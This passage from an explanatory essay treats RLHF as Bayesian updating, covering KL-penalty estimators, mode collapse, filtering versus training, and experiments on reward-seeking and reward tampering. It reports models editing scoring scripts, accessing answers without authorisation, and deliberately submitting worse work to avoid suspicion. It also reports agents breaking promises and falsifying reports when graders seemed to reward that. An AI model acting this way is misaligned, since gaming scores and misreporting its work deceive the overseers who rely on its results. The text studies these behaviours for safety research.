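Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured this shortfall. They estimated the highest reward available at each KL divergence by reweighting 10,000 of the base model's answers per prompt. They compared best-of-n with three training methods: PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF; GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt; and DPO, a direct alignment method. The tasks were to make a 7-billion-parameter model answer harmful requests safely and a 1-billion-parameter model summarise Reddit posts. The table gives the largest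 gain in reward, after trying 13 to 18 settings for each training method on each task.

| | Safety | Summarising |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.187 |
| DPO | 1.690 | 0.218 |

The PPO figure for summarising leaves out two noisy runs, which reached 0.212 and 0.214. The trained models got between 48% and 77% of the possible gain. Best-of-n got nearly all of it but needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt.

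At the highest KL divergences, the comparison slightly favors best-of-n. An estimate from 10,000 samples can't show a KL divergence above log 10,000, or 9.2, and the safety curve stops at 9.14. At that point almost all the weight is on the best of the 10,000 samples, so the estimated limit is effectively best-of-10,000. But best-of-n also stayed close to the limit at smaller divergences, where this sampling constraint doesn't force the two to agree. If the real limit at the top is higher, the training methods are further from it than the table indicates.

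All of these rewards are proxy rewards, and the benchmark didn't measure true value. A model that misses the posterior may hack more or less often than one that matches it. Suppose that in the three-answer example a network can only learn to give the same answer every time. It gets closest to the posterior by always giving the most probable answer. At β = 0.55, the good answer has a posterior probability of 52% and the hack 40%, so the network always gives the good answer. At β = 0.5, the good answer has 45% and the hack 49%, so the network always hacks.

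### A network that cannot represent the posterior

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, studies a less extreme case, where answers that pass a check get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. As β shrinks, the posterior approaches the base model with all the failing answers removed. But a language model writes one token at a time, so to match this distribution it has to adjust each token's probability to the chance that the finished answer will pass, which some networks provably can't do.

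Dymetman's example has sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences pass. The network being trained chooses each token based only on the one before, so it can't use the first token when choosing the third. At β = 0.2, it gives 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, which it can write by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, 97% of its outputs are 000. The base model, filtered to keep only passing sequences, would give about 49% of its probability to the six passing sequences other than 000, 111 and 222.

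The trained model loses variety because of the direction of the divergence. KL(π, q) averages over the answers that the trained model writes. Failing the check 10% of the time adds about 0.1/β to the divergence, and this term grows without limit as β shrinks. Always writing a single passing answer y gives a divergence of −log q(y), which levels off. At small β, the divergence is therefore lower for a model that repeats one passing answer than for a varied model that sometimes fails. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that this direction, called reverse KL, causes the loss of variety in current methods of training models to reason.

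Forward KL, or KL(q, π), is an average over the posterior's answers, so it heavily penalizes the model for dropping any of them. In Dymetman's example, the network is too limited to keep both variety and accuracy. The version that best fits the filtered distribution by forward KL keeps much more variety, but only 39% of its sequences pass, compared with 35% for the base model.

A network can collapse even when its capacity isn't the limit. Dymetman also trained one that could represent the target exactly, and at small β it still collapsed because the steep early gradient pushed it towards passing answers.

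This matters for hacking because the posterior keeps the base model's ratio of honest programs to cheats when both pass the tests, but a collapsing network might not. A cheat such as ending the program early is short and works on every problem, so it might be easier to learn than thousands of different honest solutions. Dymetman's example doesn't test this, but the sequences that survived in it were those the network could generate with a simple trick.

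### Answers that training never samples

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model writes. In the version of the three-answer example where the base model hacks once in 10,000 answers, the posterior at β = 0.25 hacks 37% of the time. But if training visits the prompt ten times and samples 16 answers each time, the hack has a 98% chance of never appearing. If it never appears, the reward can't reinforce it, and the trained model looks much safer than the posterior it was meant to match.

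This protection depends on luck, because the model may find the hack in a longer run or learn it on another prompt where it is more common. Once it does, training pushes it towards the hack. Limited sampling also misses excellent answers, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason the training methods fell so far below best-of-n.

### Penalties that do something else

Computing the KL penalty exactly would require summing over every possible text, so developers estimate it from sampled answers. The simplest estimate, K1, is log(π/π0) for each sampled token. Another, K3, is π0/π − 1 − log(π0/π), which is less noisy and never negative. Both are correct on average. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gradient depends on whether developers subtract the estimate from the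 reward or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly.

| Estimate and position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | That of a forward KL for each token | Stable |

Putting K1 in the loss adds noise to the gradient but, on average, no KL penalty, whatever the value of β, because the gradient of log π(x) averaged over the model's own samples is always zero. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) also found that several common implementations don't give the intended gradient.

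GRPO in its usual form puts K3 in the loss, so it penalises KL(π0, π) at each token. That has a different optimum. If each answer in the three-answer example is a single token, the ideal model gives an answer the probability

βπ0(x) / (λ − r(x)),

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. At β = 1, the hack's probability is 59%, compared with 10% under the intended penalty. Even at β = 2 it is 21%, compared with 3%. The base model writes the hack only 1% of the time, so a penalty averaged over the base model's answers hardly registers how common the hack has become. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar formula for whole strategies, and proves that a forward-KL penalty can still leave nearly all the probability on the strategy with the highest reward.

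Shah and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and K1 in the reward consistently beat K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the first model's average relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science, which it hadn't trained on. The other model's were 16% and 4%. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) both point to another option, K2, which is half the square of log(π/π0). K2 gives the right gradient in the loss even though its value is wrong, provided the samples come from the current model. Large training runs often use answers from a slightly older version of the model, and then none of these estimates is exact.

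Developers also clip the log ratio so that a few extreme samples don't destabilise training. Tang, Chen and He (2026) show in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that clipping reduces noise but changes the objective, and that more data doesn't remove the change. In the three-answer example at β = 1, suppose we clip the log ratio at 2. The penalty per answer then stops growing once the hack is e² (about 7.4) times as common as in the base model, and the optimal model hacks 75% of the time instead of 10%.

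### Training without a penalty

Some recent methods for training models to reason, such as DAPO and Dr. GRPO, leave out the KL penalty. Dymetman reports the argument for dropping it, which is that it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. With a pass-or-fail reward and no penalty, every distribution over passing answers gets the same perfect score. The posterior then no longer describes a single optimum of the objective, so the result depends on how training proceeds.

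The idealised path from the discussion of early stopping, which multiplies every probability by exp(εr) at each step, would preserve the ratio between two passing answers. Ordinary gradient ascent does not. It raises an answer's raw score (the number that the network converts into a probability) at a rate of

π(x) × (r(x) − average reward),

so among passing answers the common ones gain faster. Suppose the base model writes an honest program 50% of the time, a cheat that also passes 1% of the time, and a failing program otherwise. By the time the failures are down to 1%, honest programs outnumber cheats by almost 500 to 1, up from 50 to 1. Here the drift is welcome, but if the cheat had been the more common of the two, it would have crowded out the honest program in the same way.

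Dymetman cites growing evidence of such narrowing in real models. After training with automatic checks, models are more often right on a single attempt, but they sometimes solve fewer problems than the base model when given many attempts at each. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise found that variety keeps falling without a KL penalty. The penalty preserved some variety but lowered training accuracy, and the paper argues that this trade is worthwhile only when the base model is already fairly capable.

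### Counting the same evidence again

Other developers keep the penalty but periodically reset the reference model to the latest trained model. If each round reaches its optimum, the first gives

q1(x) ∝ π0(x) exp(r(x)/β).

The second round uses q1 as its prior and the same reward as its likelihood, so

q2(x) ∝ q1(x) exp(r(x)/β) ∝ π0(x) exp(2r(x)/β).

If each round of training uses the previous round's model as its prior, the target after k rounds is proportional to π0(x) exp(kr(x)/β), the same as after one round with penalty β/k. Each round updates on the same evidence again, whereas a Bayesian would need independent observations to justify the repeated updates. As k grows, the target approaches plain reward maximisation.

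The table shows this for the three-answer example with a cautious β of 2 in every round.

| Rounds | Hack | True value | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 49% | −0.04 | 0.14 | 1.74 |
| 8 | 98% | −0.97 | 0.01 | 4.45 |

No round moves the model more than 0.15, and the eighth hardly moves it because there is little left to change. A developer who monitors only the divergence from the current reference would see nothing alarming.

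A reference that continuously moves toward the model, like the moving average in *EMA Policy Gradient*, has the same effect if the reward stays fixed. If each step moves the reference's log probabilities a fraction η of the way to the model's, 1/η steps amount to about one reset. Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a KL penalty. The formula predicts this, because resetting gradually cancels the penalty.

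### Does filtering lead to less hacking?

If trained models don't match the posterior, it might be safer to filter the base model's answers without changing its weights. Researchers argued about this in the comments on Buck Shlegeris's 2022 post.

The researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) made the case for filtering. Human raters prefer an impressive fabrication to "I don't know". But in ordinary text, writing that looks well reasoned is more likely to be coherent and consistent with the facts, and a base model learns this correlation. Reinforcement learning optimises the appearance directly, which breaks the correlation. A filter only selects from texts the base model wrote, so the texts that pass should still tend to be coherent and consistent with the facts.

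Buck replied that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty only reweights the base model's answers, which doesn't obviously break correlations any more than best-of-n sampling does. He was uneasy that his argument relied on the penalty.

Sam Marks, with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, then built an example in which reinforcement learning does worse. A model has three modules: A is meant to make answers true and persuasive, B only true, and C only persuasive. Their outputs a, b and c vary randomly from answer to answer, and the model mixes them with weights that sum to one. An answer's truth is the sum of its weighted a and b. Its persuasiveness, which is all that raters can see, is the sum of its weighted a and c.

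For example, suppose the three weights are equal, a and b average 1, c averages 2, and a, b and c each have a standard deviation of 1. The base model then averages 0.67 for truth and 1 for persuasiveness. About one answer in 60 has a persuasiveness of at least 2, and an answer with a persuasiveness of exactly 2 has an expected truth of 1.17, so filtering improves truth as well. If reinforcement learning can change only the weights, it puts all the weight on C, because C is the most persuasive. Average persuasiveness is again 2, but average truth falls to 0.

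The Bayesian posterior would not do this. If we reweight the base model's answers by the exponential of their persuasiveness, just strongly enough to bring average persuasiveness to 2, average truth rises to 1.17, the same as with the filter. To produce those answers directly, the model would need A's output to average 2.5 and C's to average 3.5. Training in this example can't alter the modules, so the model can't produce the posterior. Paul Christiano pointed out that the model can't sample from the filter's distribution, and that with a KL penalty only such a limit can create the mismatch. Marks thought it quite likely that real networks can't match the reweighted distribution well. Both were more worried about the assumption that capabilities compete for a fixed total weight, which leads almost directly to the conclusion. Marks also doubted that the example explains the reward hacking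 people observe, since best-of-n leads to reward hacking too.

Erik Jenner argued that a strong enough filter can also destroy the correlation, and that filtering may seem safer only because nobody filters hard enough to match a trained model's scores. Matching a model that has moved 30 nats from the base model would take around 10 trillion samples per answer. Jenner still thought that changing a model's parameters could break correlations that selection keeps. For example, if two qualities have a correlation of 0.5, the best of 1,000 answers on one quality will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average on it and about 1.6 above average on the other. Training that raises the first quality may leave the second unchanged.

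Developers can condition a model without discarding samples by labeling texts with their human ratings, training the model to predict text that follows a given rating, and then asking for a high one. The model is still trained to reproduce a range of human answers, so it keeps more variety than one trained with reinforcement learning. Asking for a rating that good human answers often reach, instead of the highest possible, leaves less room to exploit the raters, but the exploitation returns as the requested rating rises. Conditioning on ratings is also a harder prediction problem, and performance tends to be somewhat worse.

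Later results support Buck's description of the optimum and davidad's doubts that training would reach it. In the thread, davidad predicted that gradient descent would collapse onto a few answers before the KL penalty could restore the base model's correlations, and Dymetman's small networks collapsed in much the same way. Apple's benchmark shows that PPO and GRPO increase KL divergence without getting the reward that reweighting would give. It is therefore a mistake to assume that a real RLHF model is a reweighted base model.

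Filtering does not necessarily lead to less hacking. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a result by Dubois and colleagues that best-of-n gets worse once n passes 16 when a quarter of the preference labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues' experiment is still the most direct comparison of best-of-n and reinforcement learning. As Buck noted in the thread, the relationship between proxy score and true score was similar for both methods, although reinforcement learning moved further from the base model to reach the same proxy score. If reinforcement learning were breaking the correlation, its true scores should have been clearly lower at a given proxy score.

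Davidad replied, fairly, that the "true" score in that experiment stood for a rater's quick click, whereas the worry is about the difference between a quick click and what a research group would conclude after long study. Answering this objection would require careful human judgements of answers from both methods at the same proxy score, which neither Gao and colleagues nor Apple collected. Filtering has the clear advantage of moving the model less, but no one has yet shown that it produces more truthful answers at a given score.

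### Fixing the optimiser

Before changing anything, a developer can check whether the optimiser is causing the hacking. They can reweight a sample of the base model's answers to estimate how often the posterior would hack. If the trained model hacks far more often than this estimate, the optimiser has probably failed to match the posterior, unless the sample was too small to contain the hack.

Some repairs are simple. Putting K1 in the reward gives the intended penalty, and a higher clipping threshold keeps that penalty from leveling off. In the three-answer example, a threshold of 5 would leave the penalty unchanged, because even a model that always hacks has a log ratio of only 4.6. Developers who plan to reset the reference k times without collecting new feedback can multiply β by k, so that the evidence counts only once across all the rounds.

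With a pass-or-fail reward, developers can also choose β from the pass rate they want. If the base model passes with probability A and the target is μ, then

1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) − log(A/(1 − A)).

For a pass rate of 90%, this gives β = 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. Dymetman points out that using the same β for both models would give them quite different targets.

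Preventing collapse requires a training objective that favours covering the whole target distribution. For a pass-or-fail reward, one method is to sample from the base model, discard the failures and train on the rest by ordinary next-token prediction, which minimises the forward KL from the filtered distribution. If the base model passes 10% of the time, each training example takes about ten samples. Sampling from the posterior is harder for graded rewards, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* instead uses a squared-error loss to match the model's probabilities on sampled answers to the target's. Best-of-n needs no training, but it must draw n samples for every question.

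None of these repairs changes what the reward favours. The network that could give only one answer never hacked at β = 0.55, but with a perfect optimiser it would hack 40% of the time.

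## Models that can influence their own score

A statistician chooses the likelihood before seeing the evidence, but an agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps by running commands and editing files) may be able to change the likelihood during the task. It may be able to edit the tests that decide its reward, or persuade the person or model that grades its work. Researchers call it reward tampering when a system changes the process that computes or records its reward.

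Recent models have influenced their own scores or come close to doing so. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a hidden test suite. Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

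### Tampering as a high likelihood

The formula for the posterior already covers tampering. Let x be the full record of what the agent did, and r(x) the score recorded at the end. Each x has exactly one recorded score, even if x includes an edit to the scoring script, and a run that tampers has a high likelihood.

Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, write the posterior in this form for agents that shop online, run simulated science experiments or craft items in a game. Their method steers an agent partway through a task, and for this it needs the soft value of the current state s,

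V(s) = log E[exp(future reward/β)],

where the average is over the ways the base model might continue from s. If all the reward comes at the end, the posterior multiplies the base model's probability of passing through s by exp(V(s)), up to a constant.

Suppose a coding agent opens the folder containing its scoring script in 10% of runs, and in 1% of those runs it edits the script to record a score of 10. In all other runs, it has a 30% chance of solving the task honestly and scoring 1; otherwise it fails and scores 0. At β = 1, the soft value is 5.4 with the folder open and 0.4 without. In the posterior, the agent opens the folder in 94% of runs, up from 10%, and tampers in nearly as many, up from 0.1%. Opening the folder does not itself raise the score. The increase comes entirely from reweighting runs that the base model already produces, even though it looks like a plan to gain access.

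Hwang and colleagues approximate the posterior by running several copies of the agent in parallel. At intervals they drop copies with a low estimated value and duplicate those with a high one. The model's weights never change, so the method works on commercial models that outsiders can't train, and with enough copies it outperformed GRPO. (Where the environment is random, the posterior over whole runs also favours good luck, as in control as inference.)

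They train their value estimate to predict average future reward, which takes less compute than the soft value and works well in their tests. In the example, the average reward is 0.40 with the folder open and 0.30 without, so copies that opened it would gain almost no advantage until one of them tampered. The exact posterior favors gaining access much more strongly than this approximation does.

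If the tests can only pass or fail, tampering scores 1, the same as an honest solution, so the posterior keeps the base model's ratio of 300 honest solutions to one edit. But tampering can become common on a task the agent can't solve, because editing the script is then the only way to pass. If the base model edits the script once in a thousand runs, the probability of an edit under the posterior at β = 0.1 is 96%.

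### A target that moves

The formula stops working when tampering in one run changes how later runs are scored. An agent might edit a script that every later run uses, or human graders might come to like a style because they see it so often. The reward then depends on how the model behaves overall. If developers keep training against the current scores, the model can settle only where

π(x) ∝ π0(x) exp(r(x, π)/β).

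The trained model π now appears on both sides of the equation, which can have several solutions. Suppose the base model flatters users in 5% of its answers, and graders give flattery a bonus proportional to how common it is, reaching 6β when every answer flatters. Training can then settle at 8% flattery or at 93%. A model that starts from the base model ends up at 8%, but if something pushes it past 47% during training, it continues to 93%. Bayes' rule gives only one posterior for a given prior and likelihood, so there is no longer a posterior to compare the trained model with.

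### What the formula leaves out

Even with a fixed scoring rule, the posterior applies to one prompt at a time, so it can't explain why tampering would spread to graders that weren't used in training. In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, starting with sycophancy. In a small share of runs in an environment they had never trained on, the models then rewrote the code that computed their own reward.

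The formula also has no place for what a model believes about its grader. (Belief here means information that a model has learned and acts on, whatever form it takes inside the network.) This makes it possible to test the readings against each other. Take a trained model and make two copies. Teach one that graders reward a harmless coding style f, and teach the other that graders reward the opposite style. The actual rewards in training stay as they were. On the log-odds line, each copy's preference for f is

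(base model's log-odds for f, given the belief) + (1/β) × (reward for f − reward for the opposite).

The reward term is the same for both copies, so it cancels when we subtract one copy's log-odds from the other's. This leaves the difference that the belief would have made to the base model. That difference depends on neither β nor the reward, so it should be the same early and late in training. This assumes that teaching a belief shifts the log-odds equally before and after reward training.

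If training makes reward a goal, the copies should increasingly follow their beliefs about the grader as training proceeds, even when users or developers want the opposite.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI carried out this test in July 2026. They also published a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" is hacking its reward but may do so without any belief about what a grader rewards. A reward-seeker can also behave well while its grader rewards good behaviour.

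The researchers conveyed the grader's preference by fine-tuning models on invented memos, news articles and papers. Stating it in the prompt would have been simpler, but models tend to recognise such prompts as tests. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The documents describe what people and institutions prefer and leave out how AI models behave, since a model might just copy any behaviour described.

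Models taught one authority's preference often inferred that other authorities shared it, so a model that started writing code the grader's way might have been trying to please users. To prevent this inference, each set of documents gave two authorities opposite preferences. In one set, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The two remaining authorities were OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which served as a control. The researchers did the same for two more style choices, quotation marks and error handling. Each model was trained on about 9,000 documents.

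The researchers tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one version to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The unmodified model also favoured the grader, and the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well of the three.

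The main experiment used four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. The researchers made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but smaller and less consistent on two other evaluations.

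The promise task, which also tested honesty, required an agent to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its work. One set of documents described graders who reward finishing by any means and leaders who insist on honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent broke its promise.

| What the model believes graders reward | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
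|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap grew from 0.7 to 4.2. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table. So the documents didn't teach it to lie, but it mostly stopped lying once it believed that graders rewarded honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the agent faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

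Training a model to hack rewards had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained two models to do this. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the hacking version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

These results are hard to reconcile with the simple likelihood reading, which predicts a constant gap. The gaps between users and leadership didn't grow as much, which suggests that later checkpoints aren't just absorbing documents better. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations, such as longer reasoning, and found none that accounted for the change. They can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents favours one authority.

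The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. With only one open model tested, we can't tell whether Olmo's training was too short or too narrow to produce reward-seeking, or whether the effect depends on something particular to o3.

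A defender of the likelihood reading can reply that x should include the model's written reasoning as well as its final answer. Suppose the base model occasionally works out what a grader will score highly and answers accordingly. If this reasoning leads to high rewards, it becomes more common in the posterior, and the model's answers depend more on its beliefs about graders. In the promise task, the gap of 78 percentage points at the late checkpoint would mean that answers following the grader outnumbered those following leadership by 78 in every hundred, up from 16 at the early checkpoint. This reply works, but the update can then no longer be described as a filter on finished answers. It reinforces a way of thinking, which can produce answers that were never rewarded.

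### Reward as a force that shapes habits

Alex Turner proposed a view of this kind in 2022, in a post called *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argues that reward in this sort of training is a signal that strengthens whatever computations came before it, and that a system that gets reward need not represent reward or have it as a goal. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of a cleaning robot. Training might leave the robot with a rule that activates a certain arm movement whenever it detects trash near the centre of its view. This rule reliably leads to reward but refers only to trash. If the robot came across a button that dispensed reward, the rule would not make it press the button. The robot would learn to press it only if it first did so for some other reason during training and the pressing was then reinforced.

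A well-known experiment fits this view. An agent learned to play a game that rewarded it for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. It had learned a habit that used to earn reward, and it followed that habit even when doing so no longer earned reward.

In both Turner's view and the likelihood reading, reward reweights what is already there. For Turner, it reweights computations inside the model, which can carry over to new prompts, whereas the posterior reweights outputs. Betley calls these computations cognitive patterns and thinks they may be a better vocabulary for describing language models than current terms.

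The main reply is that a habit can involve thinking about reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that tracking the grader earns a high score under almost any reward function. If a model sometimes reasons about its grader and does well as a result, the mechanism Turner describes will strengthen that reasoning. Unlike the cleaning robot, language models have read a great deal about graders and reinforcement learning before reward training begins, so they don't have to discover the idea by chance. Turner's argument means we can't infer that a model wants reward just because it was trained on reward, but a particular model still might.

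Another reply is that other motivations would do equally well in training. A model might seek a high score only because a low one could lead developers to modify it, and it would have no reason to please graders whose scores no longer had that effect. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also take such similar motivations seriously, because they pose different risks. Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that uses it as a means to something else.

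The o3 results fit context-dependent habits somewhat better than a single overriding goal. The increase varied between evaluations, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. But the late checkpoint was plainly doing more than repeating a fixed behaviour like running to the right. It changed its behaviour in response to new information about what graders wanted, much as one would expect of something with a goal.

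### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A habit that works in only one setting becomes less useful as training becomes more varied, while reasoning about the grader works in every setting. *Physics of RL*, a post on a simple mathematical model of training, expresses this as a scaling law. In the model, reward-seeking can win even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is diverse enough. On a log-log plot, the boundary between winning and losing is roughly a straight line.

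A rough calculation shows how such a line could arise. Suppose developers divide a fixed amount of training equally among m environments. If a habit works in just one environment, 1/m of the training reinforces it, so the model takes m times as long to learn it. Reasoning about the grader works in every environment, so all the training reinforces it. But it starts with a small probability p, and gradient ascent strengthens rare behaviour slowly, so learning it takes a time proportional to 1/p. The model therefore learns this reasoning before the habits if m is greater than some constant divided by p. If the reasoning is a hundred times rarer at the start, it takes a hundred times as many environments for the model to learn it first.

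Neither version of the likelihood reading gives this result. Suppose the base model reasons about the grader 1% of the time, and passes 90% of the time when it does and 60% when it doesn't. With a pass-or-fail reward and a very small β, that 1% rises to 1.5% in the posterior for any one prompt. Adding environments doesn't change this, because each prompt has its own optimum. A Bayesian could instead treat "this model reasons about graders" as one hypothesis about all the environments. Each environment would then multiply the odds by 1.5. A prior a hundred times lower would require only about 11 more environments, whereas in the gradient calculation it requires a hundred times as many.

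In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood set out a more general theory in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They aim to find which pressures spread misaligned traits, so that developers can address the cause. They have tested the framework on several training set-ups and models.

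For the ideal update on a single prompt, the earlier covariance formula gives the change in a trait's frequency. Let V be 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest; the change is then the covariance between V and the normalised likelihood w. But that formula can't describe how reward in one environment changes behaviour in another. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, similarly distinguishes actions from motivations. Rewarding an action highly makes the model more skilled at it and also strengthens the motivation behind it, and both effects spread to similar tasks. A change to training can therefore have the intended effect on actions and an unintended one on motivations.

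### Remedies for a model that seeks reward

Developers can secure the reward channel by keeping tests and scoring scripts where the agent can't alter them. This makes sense on both readings. On the likelihood reading, it corrects the scores of runs that tamper. In the coding example, giving those runs a score of 0 cuts tampering from 94% to 0.07%. How much developers need to secure depends on the reading. If training only reweights the base model's runs, they can concentrate on tampering methods that the base model sometimes tries. A model that seeks reward may look for another method when one is blocked, so developers also need to guard against methods that no earlier run has tried.

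Another defense is decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2020. The agent draws two actions independently, carries out one and gets a rating for the other. Suppose an honest action deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves −1, but carrying out the tampering changes whatever rating is being recorded to 10. In ordinary training, tampering earns 10 and the honest action earns 1, so training favors tampering. With decoupled approval, the corrupted rating goes to whichever action was drawn for rating, honest or not. If the agent tampers a fraction t of the time, the honest action's average rating is still higher than tampering's by 2(1 − t). The method fails if the corruption specifically raises the ratings of tampering.

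The likelihood reading partly captures this idea. It implies that a tampered score is no evidence of quality, because a bad answer could have obtained it just as easily. But it takes each output's score as given, so it can't represent how carrying out one action affects the rating of another, which is the effect decoupled approval depends on.

Remedies that remove the incentive fit the likelihood reading less well. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving a model what it wants when this is easy to do, as long as the model isn't caught behaving dangerously. Reward-seeking is a leading candidate, since developers can give high scores with almost no effort. A satisfied model would have less to gain from disempowering its developers and might be more willing to reveal what it wants. This makes no sense on the likelihood reading, because if developers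 added the same extra reward to every output, the constant would cancel against Z and leave the posterior unchanged. The proposal can work only if the model has preferences to satisfy, and even then those preferences might not be easy to satisfy.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* assumes that flawed training will produce some bad motivation. It proposes that developers try to make that motivation a harmless form of reward-seeking, designed in advance, rather than a desire for long-term power. Someone thinking about the base model's associations might also have arrived at this idea, since inoculation prompting likewise tries to change what a model learns from a hack.

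Under the simple likelihood reading, there is less reason to test for reward-seeking than to try any other remedy, because reward training shouldn't change the result. Under the goal reading, the test is essential, because a reward-seeker can score well on an alignment evaluation simply by expecting good behaviour to earn a high score there. Training against the misbehaviour developers find may then teach it only what graders check. More varied training examples may not help either, because a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what graders want behaves the same as an aligned model on all of them. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend testing checkpoints during training instead of waiting for the finished model.

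## Whether a reward is evidence at all

The experiments on beliefs about graders tested whether trained models behave like posteriors. That description is itself open to doubt, since no one observes the optimality event, and exp(r/β) is its probability only because someone stipulated it. If a reward isn't evidence, calling reward hacking a faulty update may be only a figure of speech.

### Updating without a likelihood

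One reply does without the invented event altogether. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, show how to update beliefs when we can score guesses but have no probability model of the data. Suppose we want to know the median wage in a country and have no idea what the distribution of wages looks like. A guess θ incurs a loss of |θ − x| on a person who earns x. After seeing x, we update by

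new belief in θ ∝ (old belief in θ) × exp(−loss of θ on x).

Statisticians call this generalised Bayes, and they call the result a Gibbs posterior. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the formula becomes Bayes' rule.

Bissiri and colleagues derive the update rule from two requirements. The new beliefs should minimise their expected loss plus some measure of distance from the old beliefs, and updating on two observations in turn should give the same result as updating on both together. They prove that the distance must be the KL divergence. If the loss is −r(x)/β, the sum to minimise is −J/β, where J is the penalised reward, so minimising it is the same as maximising J, the standard training objective.

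The second requirement, called coherence, is strict enough to rule out the chi-squared penalty. With its threshold fixed at zero, that penalty multiplies each answer's probability by the answer's reward and rescales. In the three-answer example, a single update on twice the reward gives 5.7% hacks, while two successive updates on the original reward give 15%. Yet the chi-squared penalty protects better against enormous errors. *Generalized Posteriors in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2020) describes this definition of coherence as restrictive. Coherence is more attractive for combining sound observations than for handling scores that may be badly wrong.

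A bigger difference between the two cases is in what is unknown. A country has a median wage whatever anyone believes about it, and the posterior concentrates on the true figure as data accumulate. In reward training, an answer takes the place of θ. The natural unknown would be which answer is best, but the base model's probabilities are not beliefs about that. The model writes the mediocre answer 49% of the time because people often write such things, not because the answer has a 49% chance of being best. If the unknown were the best answer, enough feedback should put all the probability on one answer, which is the distribution collapse that Korbak and colleagues want to avoid. Anyone who borrows the justification for generalised Bayes must either accept that collapse or explain what the posterior is a belief about.

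*A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) addresses a similar problem by building a Gibbs posterior over counterfactual explanations, which are changed inputs that would have led a model to a different decision. The paper notes that the known guarantees concern estimating a parameter, and it claims no such guarantee for its own posterior.

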